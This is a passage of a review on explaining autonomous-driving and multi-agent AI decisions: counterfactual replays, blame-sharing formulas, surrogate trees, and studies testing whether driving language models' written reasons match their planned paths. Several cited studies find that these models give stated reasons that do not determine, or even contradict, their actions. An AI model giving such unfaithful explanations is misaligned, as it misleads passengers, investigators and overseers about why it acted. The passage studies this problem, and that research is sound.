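1. A language model that can also process images receives pictures from several cameras, the car's recent movements and a text prompt.
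2. It writes a short "chain of causation", which links a driving decision to the things that caused it. At the junction, this might be "yield, because a car is approaching from the right".
3. A second network receives the language model's internal data on the images, the movements and the written reason. It starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a series of accelerations and curves.
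4. The software converts these into a path for the car.

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) quotes a prompt for generating the reasoning first and then the path.

The language model learns to write reasons from examples. NVIDIA's team used software, with human help, to label a large collection of driving scenes. The labels record what an annotator took to be the reason for a manoeuvre. The team then used reinforcement learning to make the model's written reasons consistent with its driving. A model can become good at writing such reasons without special access to the workings of its own network.

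The second network receives the images and the car's movements as well as the reason, so it could find a path without using the reason, even though the order of the steps suggests that the reason determines the path. This may be why contradictory reasons barely changed the path of a later version in *CausalDriveBench* (2026), and why *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that a stated left or right turn did not reliably predict the path. CW-Net's design is stricter because its scoring layer receives only the concepts.

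According to *NaviDriveVLM* (2026), most driving models that write reasons use them as a supplementary explanation rather than as a separate input to the controls. *NaviDriveVLM* uses a large "Navigator" to reason and a small "Driver" to plan the motion with its guidance. *GridDriver* (2026) predicts the path, a set of driving indicators and an explanation together. Its developers ran it in real time on a research vehicle to see what it would have done, without letting it steer.

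Written reasons are the easiest explanations for a passenger to understand, and they can mention anything the labels covered, including a police officer's gesture or a ball rolling into the road. They require a model trained to write them, so they can't be added to the Tartu network without retraining it. A sentence also leaves out nearly everything the network computed. "Yield, because a car is approaching from the right" does not show how close that car had to be for car A to yield, or what car A would have done if the other car had come from the left.

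## Explaining an outcome that several controllers produced together

A decision tree can show that car A went because it detected no car within three seconds on its right, but not whether the cars would still have crashed if car A had approached a little faster or if car B had braked. Answering that requires a model of both controllers, because the outcome depends on how each car would have responded to the other.

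### Rewinding a crash

Researchers usually approach such questions through counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened had one thing been different. The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Rewind the recording to a moment before the event.
2. Change one thing, such as an action by car A.
3. Simulate forward from there, letting every other controller respond to the change.
4. Repeat this many times, since chance affects the result, and compare the outcomes with those of replays without the change.

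Suppose car A slows briefly for a pothole three seconds before the junction. Car B's policy has learned that cars which slow down usually give way, so car B carries on. Car A then speeds up again and the cars crash. An investigator runs 100 simulated replays for each possible change, with these invented results:

| Change | Crashes in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Remove a parked van | 78 |
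| Car A keeps its speed instead of slowing | 12 |
| Car B stops before the junction | 2 |
| Car A stops before the junction | 1 |

A gap of two crashes between batches of 100 could easily be luck, so the van made no detectable difference. Each of the other changes prevents most of the crashes, so by this test the crash had several causes. The counts do not show who was responsible. Under the highway code, car A should have stopped, because car B came from its right and had priority. Car A could also usually have avoided the crash by keeping its speed, but only because car B would have given up its priority.

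The responses in step 3 make a large difference. When car A keeps its speed, there are 12 crashes if car B responds, but 55 if car B repeats its recorded movements, because it no longer waits for car A. Engineers who test a controller against a fixed recording of other traffic would get 55.

### Varying the traffic at random

CEMA, an algorithm from Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, uses replays to explain one vehicle's decision. Instead of testing a single change, it lets the rest of the traffic vary at random and looks for whatever tends to accompany the decision. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, CEMA works as follows:

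1. It rewinds to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 futures. In each one, it draws a destination and a path for every other vehicle from the probabilities that a prediction program gives them, and the passenger's car plans its own route in response.
3. It records whether the lane change happened, how each vehicle moved, and how the car scored on journey time, collisions and smoothness.
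4. It ranks the possible reasons and puts the highest-ranked ones into a ready-made sentence.

CEMA ranks the car's purposes separately from causes in the traffic. To rank purposes, it takes the average score on each measure in futures with the lane change and subtracts the average in futures without it. If the difference is biggest for journey time, the answer is that changing lanes gets the car to its destination sooner.

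To find causes in the traffic, CEMA describes each vehicle's movements with yes-or-no features, such as "slower than us" or "stops". It then fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the lane change from a weighted sum of these features, and ranks the features by weight, largest first. This follows a psychological theory that people see something as a cause when it most consistently accompanies the outcome across the alternatives they imagine.

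In one simulated test, the car moved to the left lane after another vehicle cut in front of it and slowed to turn right. CEMA ranked saving time as the main purpose of the lane change and the other vehicle's slowing as a main cause. A separate regression on the seconds before the lane change also identified the other vehicle's cutting in as a cause. CEMA's explanations agreed with those of experts in all four scenarios that Gyevnar and colleagues tested. When they enlarged the first scenario to 20 vehicles, which gave 180 features, the same causes still ranked highest. The rankings also changed little when they simulated fewer futures or made the predictions less accurate.

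CEMA was tested in only four scenarios, and in all of them the car had a complete view of the traffic. The car's planner was also designed to be interpretable, although CEMA would work with a neural network. A more basic problem is that CEMA relies on correlation. If a van always brakes when car B appears, the regression cannot determine which of them car A yielded to. Rerunning the scene without the van would show which one it was.

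### Letting a language model choose the changes

CEMA's successor, AXIS, does make specific changes, and a language model chooses them. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give the model a written description of the scene, the user's question and four commands for a simulator:

| Command | Effect |
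|---|---|
| remove | Runs the scene again without a particular vehicle |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a given time |
| add | Puts in another vehicle with a given start and destination |
| what | Reports what a vehicle is doing at a given time |

After each command, the simulator returns the vehicles' movements and the car's rewards as text. The language model drafts an explanation and chooses another command, for up to ten rounds, and then writes a final answer. In the lane-change example, it might remove the vehicle in front, and the simulation would show the car staying in its lane. It might then force the car to stay in its lane with the other vehicle present, and the journey would be slower and less safe. AXIS has no formula for ranking causes, so the language model decides which results matter.

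Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another language model compared the explanations with an expert's account and scored their correctness from 1 to 5. AXIS raised every model's average score by 0.23 to 0.64 points compared with the same model working without a simulator. The standard errors were large relative to these gains, at around 0.3 points. The comparison also favoured AXIS, because its score for each question came from its best-rated round, while the unaided model had only one attempt. The scoring model also tried to predict the car's next action from the explanations, and AXIS made these predictions more accurate for two of the five models and less accurate for three.

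AXIS did worst with irrational drivers and hidden vehicles. The language models seemed to treat every driver as obeying the rules, so they never commanded a vehicle to break them. When a building hid a vehicle, they either missed its influence or treated every other vehicle as hidden. Crash investigators would need help with these cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. An investigator could also enter the missing commands by hand.

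### Splitting an effect between the agents and their surroundings

In the junction example, the replays show that car A's slowing mattered, but not how it led to the crash. Slowing changed both where car A was a second later and what car B did. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two effects.

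Their replays use only chance events that are consistent with the recording, so a replay with no changes always ends in the crash. Suppose that the other counts stay the same as before:

| Car A, three seconds before the junction | Both cars' later actions | Safe crossings in 100 replays |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | As recorded | 0 |
| Keeps its speed | Whatever they would then have done | 88 |
| Slows | What they would have done if car A had kept its speed | 60 |
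| Keeps its speed | As recorded | 45 |

The total effect of keeping its speed is 0.88, the rise in the probability of a safe crossing. The third row isolates the part that passes through the agents' later choices. Car A still slows, but car B waits as it would have done for a car that kept its speed. That gives 0.60 and not 0.88, because car A now arrives late and car B sometimes sets off before it has passed. The remaining 0.28 comes from the cars' physical positions and speeds. As a formula,

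total effect = agent effect − reverse state effect

where the reverse state effect is 0.60 − 0.88 = −0.28. This is the change in the outcome if car A slows after all but both cars' later actions stay as they would have been without the slowing.

Measuring the physical part from the last row, where car A keeps its speed and all later actions stay as recorded, would count some replays twice, because either change alone would have prevented the crash in those replays. The last row gives 0.45, and 0.60 + 0.45 is more than the total of 0.88.

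Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the formula to a simulated patient with sepsis. An AI system recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one failed treatment, overriding the AI at the tenth step would have given the patient an 82 per cent chance of recovery. About 37 percentage points of this came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 45 from the direct effect on the patient.

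The agents' part can be divided further with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The rule adds the agents one at a time, notes how much each one changes the result, and averages over every possible order. Suppose that changing only car B's later actions gives 50 safe crossings, changing only car A's gives 4, and changing both gives the 60 in the table. Then

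car B's share = ½ [0.50 + (0.60 − 0.04)] = 0.53

car A's share = ½ [0.04 + (0.60 − 0.50)] = 0.07

The shares always add up to the total agent effect. In the sepsis simulator, adding the separate effects of the AI and the clinician missed the joint effect by up to 95 per cent. But the calculation has to consider every possible group of agents, and there are more than four billion groups for the 32 vehicles in one of the Tartu training scenes.

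An agent can respond to a change and still receive no share. In another test, a language model instructed two simulated delivery workers. When one worker picked up a different object, the model changed its instruction, but its share was zero because it could not affect the surroundings directly. An investigator asking why the worker went somewhere else would still need to know about the instruction.

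Triantafyllou and colleagues also suggest using the shares to assign blame. A clinician can be expected to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system will react to it, so the clinician in their example would bear 73.5 per cent of the blame for the decision. Similar reasoning would excuse car A's company from car B's share, leaving it with (0.88 − 0.53) / 0.88, or about 40 per cent. But drivers know that slowing near a junction can look like giving way, so a court might expect car A's designers to have foreseen car B's reaction. Whether they should have foreseen it must be judged separately, because the calculation only shows how much the company's share depends on the answer.

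These numbers also rely on an assumption that recordings cannot confirm. Suppose car B goes in half of all meetings, whether or not car A slows. Car B's choice on each occasion might be the same either way, or car A's slowing might always reverse it. Both possibilities fit the records, but they imply different answers about what would have happened in this crash if car A had acted differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between them by assuming, roughly, that chance factors that favor going in one case also favor it in the other. They acknowledge that real systems often violate assumptions of this kind.

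### Scoring each agent's importance

In a large team, it may help to know which agents mattered before asking about particular actions. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls an agent important at a given moment if the team's total reward changes a lot when that agent acts at random.

Trying random actions for every combination of agents and moments would take far too many runs. The EMAI method therefore trains an extra controller, called a masking agent, for each agent in the team. At every step, the masking agent either leaves its agent's action alone or replaces it with a random one. Training rewards the masking agents for randomising as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to normal. They learn to leave the important actions alone, so a low probability of randomising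 means high importance.

Chen and colleagues checked the scores by randomising the top-ranked agent's actions at each step and measuring the change in reward. They divided this by the change from randomising the actions of an agent picked by chance. For example, if the usual reward is 20, and it falls to 12 in the first case and 16 in the second, the ratio is 8/4 = 2. EMAI had the highest ratio in all seven tasks, which involved simulated battles, football and navigation. Its ratios were 11 to 118 per cent higher than those of the other methods. In a battle with a team of 27 agents, the other methods did about as well as picking an agent by chance, or worse.

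An agent can get a high importance score from EMAI without being at fault. A car that brakes just in time to prevent a crash would score highly, because a random action at that moment could have been disastrous. If either of two cars could have prevented a crash alone, randomising one car's actions may not change the outcome, so EMAI can give that car a misleadingly low score. The method assumes that the whole team shares one reward, whereas cars from rival companies have separate ones. It also measures the effect of random actions, which are unlike the mistakes a trained driving policy usually makes.

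Chen and colleagues used the scores to improve the teams' results by replacing some actions of the top-ranked agents with actions from successful runs. They also showed that an attacker could do more damage by distorting the observations of those same agents.

### Asking why a team does not follow another plan

People who supervise a team of robots may expect a different plan from the one the robots follow. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, answer questions about such differences. In their example, three robots must put out a fire, clear an obstacle and rescue a victim. A user might ask why robots I and II do not clear the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone.

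The method runs the trained robots many times and condenses the runs into a graph. Each point in the graph represents the tasks that each robot has completed so far, and each arrow shows how often the robots went from one point to another. A single route through the graph can be written as a table of which robots do which tasks and in what order. This table summarizes the joint policy for the user.

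The user's question then becomes a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

P>0 [ ◇ (I and II clear the obstacle ∧ ◇ II fights the fire) ]

The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The formula is true if there is any chance that robots I and II clear the obstacle and robot II later fights the fire. A program called a probabilistic model checker searches every route through the graph for one where this happens.

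If it finds none, the method runs the robots ten more times, starting from situations that already match part of the user's plan, especially those with few earlier samples. It adds the results to the graph. If the plan still fails at a task, the method finds the shortest set of conditions that distinguishes the situations in which the robots completed that task from the others. For example, the robots might have to put out the fire before they can clear the obstacle. The method then corrects that part of the plan and checks the plan again, repeating this until it has explained every failure. In tests with up to nine agents, this took between about one second and two minutes.

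This method gives stronger evidence that a plan is possible than that it is impossible. If it finds a plan possible, every step has occurred in some run, though perhaps not all in the same one. A negative result means only that the plan did not appear in the sample, so it is probably impossible. That may be good enough for a warehouse, but if two cars enter a junction together once in a million crossings, the graph will almost certainly not include it. Saulières nevertheless sees a wider role for model checking, because testing a policy against a set of properties could show in more detail what an agent has learned.

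The 2023 method assumes that one joint policy controls the robots with a full view of the situation. Boggess, Kraus and Feng's later paper, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), considers robots that act on their own observations and have no shared clock. If robot 1's log has task A before task C, and robot 2's log has task B before task C, neither log shows whether A came before B. The new method merges the logs into a diagram and draws an arrow between two tasks only if the logs show their order. The explanations keep this uncertainty, for example by stating that task A must come before task C and that task B may need to. Logs from two crashed cars raise the same problem if their clocks differ by more than the time between the cars' arrivals.

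For nine robots with seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 points on average, compared with 534 for an older method that drew a separate graph for each robot. People also answered more questions correctly with the new summaries. However, 100 runs of this team produced 100 different diagrams, so each diagram describes one run, not the whole policy. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the answer to a question about when they perform a task listed 153 possible conditions and no certain ones, which is accurate but more than most supervisors could use.

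### Growing the agents' decision trees together

Another option is to replace every network with a decision tree, so that people can read the joint policy directly. The VIPER method copies a network into a tree, and *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends it to several agents.

The simpler version, IVIPER, trains each agent's tree separately while the other agents keep using their networks. This works well if only one agent will switch to a tree. If all of them switch, each tree has to coordinate with other trees after being trained to coordinate with networks. Small trees copy their networks imperfectly, so one agent's mistakes can disrupt another's actions.

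The full version, MAVIPER, grows the trees together, adding one level of tests to each agent's tree in turn. Before choosing each test, it predicts what all the completed trees will do. It ignores recorded situations in which too few trees would make the right choice, because one agent's correct action may achieve little if its teammates act incorrectly.

MAVIPER also changes how VIPER weights situations, by averaging over the other agents' possible actions. VIPER's weight for the junction was 1.70 when car B was certain to go. If car B yields, car A does better to go, so yielding is car A's worst choice and the weight is zero. If both of car B's actions count equally, the average is 0.85.

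In one experiment, two defenders had to cover two targets while an opponent tried to reach the real target without knowing which one it was. IVIPER's trees mostly made both defenders focus on the real target, while MAVIPER's usually made each defender focus on a different one. Against a range of opponents, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded about 77 per cent of the time and IVIPER's 33 per cent. Separately, when a single agent switched to a tree with at most six levels of tests, the team kept at least 75 per cent of its original performance in most settings.

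These were very simple simulations with a handful of agents moving on a plane, so they say little about traffic.

### When the other controller belongs to a competitor

Every method here needs information about all the agents involved. To explain a crash between cars A and B, car A's company would need the following from car B:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| CEMA | A model that predicts car B's possible movements |
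| AXIS | A simulator in which car B responds realistically |
| Effect decomposition | Car B's policy, and an assumption about how chance affects it |
| EMAI | The ability to run car B's controller and override its actions |
| "Why not" questions (2023) | The ability to run both controllers together many times |
| Summaries of separate policies (2026) | Car B's log from each run |
| MAVIPER | Car B's trained network and its value estimates |

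An organisation that owns all the agents involved, such as a warehouse operator or the owner of a fleet in which two cars collide, can supply every agent's policy. Competing companies have commercial reasons to keep their controllers secret, and legal reasons too after a crash, while a human driver has no policy to supply.

Some newer methods require even more cooperation. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) describes a method related to EMAI and tests it on several tasks, including simulated motorway driving. The agents exchange information about the situations in which the method has randomised their actions, so that they do not all explore the same ones. Rival companies would have to agree to this exchange.

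Car A's company could instead train a substitute for car B's controller on recordings of how car B's fleet behaves in traffic. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest learning such a model for AXIS when enough data exist. The substitute is likely to be least accurate in rare situations, which include most crashes.

In the junction example, an inaccurate substitute for car B could exaggerate the effect of car A slowing. Suppose the substitute waits whenever car A keeps its speed. The replays then give 12 crashes in 100 when car A keeps its speed and 80 when it slows, so the company concludes that slowing caused the crash. If the real car B would have carried on regardless of car A's speed, the first figure should be 55, and slowing mattered much less. Car B's company could run its own replays with a substitute for car A and reach yet another conclusion. Without access to both controllers, a court could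 not tell which replays to believe.

An independent investigator could run both real controllers in the same simulator. Replays and EMAI require only each controller's responses, so neither company would have to show its network to the other. MAVIPER also requires the controllers' value estimates. Both companies would still have to keep the exact version of the software that was driving, supply it in a form that works with the shared simulator, and accept that the results might count against them.

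## Testing whether explanations are true and useful

Explanations need testing before anyone relies on them, because two companies can replay the same crash and reach opposite conclusions. An explanation may be false. For example, car A's screen might read "yielding to a car from the right" when the network had reacted to a shadow. A true explanation may still be no help to the person reading it, as when a passenger is shown an accurate list of the 40 inputs that mattered most to a decision. Experiments on the controller can show that an explanation is false, but finding out whether it is useful requires experiments with people.

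### Agreement between a surrogate and its controller

For a surrogate, such as a decision tree copied from a network, the usual measure is fidelity. This is the share of states in which the surrogate and the controller choose the same action:

fidelity = (number of test states where π̂(s) = π(s)) / (number of test states)

Here π is the controller and π̂ is the surrogate. Suppose engineers test two surrogates for car A on 100,000 recorded states, of which 500, or 0.5 per cent, are near-collisions:

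| | Agreement in 99,500 ordinary states | Agreement in 500 near-collisions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 100% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Tree 2 | 98% | 100% | 98.0% |

Tree 1 has the higher fidelity, but anyone who used it to predict car A's behaviour in an emergency would be wrong every time. Engineers can avoid this problem by reporting fidelity for near-collisions separately. Even then, the 500 near-collision states may come from only 25 events, because at ten decisions a second, a near-collision that lasts two seconds produces 20 almost identical states.

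Even a decision tree with perfect fidelity to a network may decide for different reasons. On sunny days, for example, a tree that yields to car B may always agree with a network that yields to car B's shadow. To find out whether the network responds to the car or its shadow, engineers have to intervene, for instance by editing the shadow out of the images and running the network again. Most good tests of faithfulness use interventions like this.

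### Early tests of saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. If a map shows what a trained network relies on, destroying the training should change the map. The researchers replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the maps. Some methods passed, but guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, kept producing nearly the same maps because it mostly traced the edges in the picture. Such a map would outline car B sharply even if car A's network had learned nothing about cars.

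Passing the check is only weak evidence that a saliency map is right, since a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong things. Atrey, Clary and Jensen used a more demanding test in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). Researchers had used saliency maps to support claims about Atari-playing agents, such as that an agent aims for the tunnel it has opened through a wall of bricks. Atrey and colleagues turned claims like this into predictions and tested them by altering the game, for example by moving the tunnel or changing the displayed score. The results often failed to support the claims. They concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

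### Whether driving models act on their written reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with different information removed to test whether a model's written reasons shape the path it plans. The full model received camera images and a text giving the car's speed, recent positions and route, then wrote out its reasoning before planning a path.

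The team scored the plans over three seconds in two ways. The open-loop score compares the plan with what a human driver did. For the closed-loop score, the plan steers a simulated car while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

| Version of the model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Full model, with a contradictory decision put into its reasoning | 92.39 | 92.17 |
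| Trained without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Trained without reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Trained without the text on speed, positions and route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model that received no images of the road scored as well as the others. It had learned to extend the car's recent movement, which is usually a good guess for the next three seconds. The reasoning made no measurable difference, even when it contradicted the plan.

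Song and colleagues then mirrored the car's recent positions left to right, so that a leftward drift became a rightward one. The planned path also switched sides, but in every output they inspected from one model, the written reasoning still supported the original direction.

These models learned to reason from examples that another language model, GPT-4.1, had written after seeing the path the human driver went on to take. This made it easy for a model to match those paths without using the reasoning.

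*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* tests four models that other groups had already released, including two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. The researchers keep the images the same, edit the model's own reasoning and let it plan a new path. They measure the average distance between the old and new paths. Since any new wording might shift the path a little, they also try a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtract its effect:

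effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

For comparison, they also blank the cameras. The table gives the average shifts in metres:

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision contradicted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text matters more than its content. Contradicting ORION's decision has no more effect than rephrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. It plans almost the same path without reasoning, but a false reason can make it deviate from that path.

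The researchers call the link between reasoning and action weak because changing what the reasoning says had at most 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. This comparison may understate the link, since losing every camera is a drastic change. Contradicting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path by about 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane, though some of the shift may have been along the lane.

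The researchers also checked whether the models' planned paths matched their stated reasoning. When AutoVLA's reasoning stated a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. The same was true in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is about the rate expected by chance. The test may understate the consistency of the Alpamayo models, because their reasoning often describes small movements within a lane. A car that moves slightly to the right in its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up further left than it started, and the test would apparently count this as a contradiction.

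AutoVLA's results show why an explanation that matches a car's actions may not identify their cause. The model's text is a good predictor of which way the car will go, but changing the text has little effect on the path, probably because the images and route instructions determine both. The text could therefore help a passenger predict the next manoeuvre, but an investigator could not treat it as the cause.

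In another experiment, the researchers erased an object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but the planned path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left", yet the model planned much the same path.

*CausalDriveBench* seems to give a more negative result for Alpamayo-1.5, since the model's path stayed the same across mutually incompatible reasons. But that result comes from a single scene, so it deserves less weight than the shift of 0.64 metres, which is an average from a set of 349 driving events.

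The main part of *CausalDriveBench* tests 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes, such as whether a parked car affects what the driver does. The best model answers 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for random guessing. Models that answer well do not plan noticeably better paths. The correlation between accuracy and path error is −0.1, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Because the comparison is between models, it also cannot show whether any one model uses its own reasons when planning.

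### Training models to write truer reasons

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action, since reasoning can do one without the other. They compared a version of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. Its paths often improved even when its written reasons stayed the same or got worse.

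The team's strict definition of faithfulness requires the description of the scene to lead to a justification, the justification to a decision, and the decision to a path, without bypassing any step. If someone changes the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right. Running such interventions throughout training is impractical, so the team instead checks whether the parts are consistent with one another. The reasoning must pass all five checks, which include whether the description matches the scene and whether the path carries out the decision.

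The team trained a separate model, called Pinocchio, to make these checks, and rewarded a driving model for passing them. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, the results were:

| Training | Reasoning that passed all five checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Examples, then reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Examples, then reward for accurate paths and consistency | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

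Consistency improved a lot with a small loss of accuracy, but nearly four in ten outputs still contained a contradiction. Google's Gemini both labelled the examples from which Pinocchio learned and judged the results, so part of the gain may come from Pinocchio learning patterns in Gemini's labels. However, Gemini's judgements matched those of most human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check.

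The team also used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6 per cent of them, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference is about two scenes, far too few to show that training for consistency makes a car safer in emergencies.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not establish it. Car A's network could pass all five checks if it output "yield, because a car is approaching from the right" and then yielded every time, even though its braking depended on the shadow.

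*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes better training examples. A rule-based planner chooses a path, and software turns the planner's record of its constraints, safety checks and scores into written reasons. A driving model then learns from the path and the reasons together. These examples avoid the weakness of those GPT-4.1 wrote in hindsight, because the reasons come from the process that produced the path. But the reasons describe how the planner chose the path, and the model that learns to imitate it could still choose the path in some other way. Researchers would have to edit the model's reasoning to find out whether it does.

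### Liking an explanation and understanding the system

Studies of whether explanations help people measure several different outcomes:

| Outcome | Test at the junction |
|---|---|
| Liking | People rate the explanation as clear, complete or satisfying |
| Prediction | People forecast whether car A will go, and researchers check the forecasts |
| Fault detection | People pick out crossings where car A has a defect, without flagging sound ones |
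| Trust calibration | People rely on car A more when it is reliable and less when it is not |

CEMA explains a car's decision by simulating many versions of the surrounding traffic. Gyevnar and colleagues focused their study of it on liking and trust. They showed 54 people animated driving scenes and asked them to explain the automated car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated ten explanations per scene from 1 to 5, drawn at random from a pool of five by CEMA and the 25 best by people.

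The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's on average, which could be due to chance. When the researchers did not mark CEMA's explanations in bold, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant. CEMA can therefore write explanations that people like at least as much as those written by other lay people. The ratings do not show whether anyone understood the car better, and a fluent but false explanation might have scored just as well.

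The study of AXIS, CEMA's successor, used the language model Claude 3.5 instead of human participants to answer the questionnaires. Five language models each produced explanations with AXIS and alone, and Claude rated the AXIS explanations higher for only two of them. It often deducted points for leaving out exact times and distances, which people might prefer to do without. Claude also predicted where the car was heading, and its predictions were more accurate with AXIS for four of the five models. With GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 59 to 73 per cent, but each figure has a standard error of about 10 points. Gyevnár and colleagues recommend a study with people.

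Two small studies of robot teams provide better evidence on prediction. Boggess and colleagues gave 20 people summaries of what a team does and asked questions such as whether one task must always come before another. Each participant used both the new merged summaries and the older separate graphs. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the merged summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs.

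However, the participants rated the new summaries higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. They learned more from the new format but didn't like it much more, possibly because the older one looked like a familiar flowchart. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they would have missed most of the benefit.

In the second study, 21 people used explanations to predict what the robots would do. They made more correct predictions with the new explanations, which also list conditions that may apply, than with the older ones. The average improvement was between two and three standard deviations, depending on the type of question. Effects this large are rare in research with people, and the study's design partly explains them. The older explanations came from a method for single agents and left out information about the rest of the team that participants needed. Each person also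 answered only two questions of each type with each method.

These results are consistent with the experiments in Buijsman's review, in which explanations failed to improve people's predictions. Participants in those experiments had to infer from a few examples or importance scores how a system would treat new inputs, whereas Boggess and colleagues' explanations stated the conditions for a task more or less directly. People seem to predict better when an explanation contains the rule they need than when they have to infer it.

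Neither robot study had a group that received no explanation, so they show only that one method is better than another. Amitai and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues that did include such a group. Participants tried to understand an agent that played a simple strategy game, and only those given both saliency maps and a breakdown of the agent's expected rewards did significantly better than the group without explanations.

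### Noticing errors and trusting the right amount

In the Motional trials, the concept display made a safety driver wary of a car that kept stopping correctly for a cyclist, and the team later found a real defect in the car's planner. This case is encouraging, but it doesn't show how reliably such displays help people find defects. A proper test would plant known defects in some of the drives and count both the defects people found and their false alarms. Counting false alarms matters because an explanation that made people suspicious of everything would be useless, even though they would catch every defect.

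Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, came somewhat closer to such a test by giving people wrong explanations. The 39 participants each wore a virtual-reality headset and took three simulated rides of about four minutes, in an order that varied between people, in an automated car that announced what it saw and why it acted. On one ride the announcements were vague, with "vehicle" used for a cyclist and "traffic sign" for a red light. On the other two they were specific, but about 5 per cent contained a mistake on one ride and about 50 per cent on the other, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. The mistakes never affected the driving, which was safe and legal throughout.

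| Average response | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Participants pressed a button when the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it about three times as often when half the announcements were wrong as when hardly any were. Their anxiety was also higher, and both differences were statistically significant. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking on the car.

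Passengers' ratings on the safety scale differed by only 0.04 points between the ride with vague explanations and the ride with few mistakes, so the data do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe.

It is hard to say whether the anxious passengers were right to worry. They were in no more danger on these rides than before, but a car that often mistakes pedestrians for cyclists may well make a dangerous mistake on another day. The vague announcements would have kept passengers calm whether the car's perception was good or bad. This suits a company that wants contented customers, but it prevents passengers from matching their trust to the car's reliability.

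That match is trust calibration, and a rise in trust does not establish it. The CEMA study found slightly more trust among people who answered the trust questions after reading explanations than among those who answered before. *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (Kim and Park, 2025) found that trust increased among 45 experienced drivers after they read a language model's advice on three dangerous traffic situations. But neither study varied how reliable the system was, so we can't tell whether the drivers' trust would have fallen, as it should have, if half the model's advice had been dangerous.

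An invented example shows how greater trust can do harm. Supervisors watch car A make 1,000 crossings, and it is about to make a mistake in 100 of them:

| | Interventions when car A is wrong | Interventions when car A is right | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 40 | 110 | 60 |
| With explanations | 20 | 40 | 80 |

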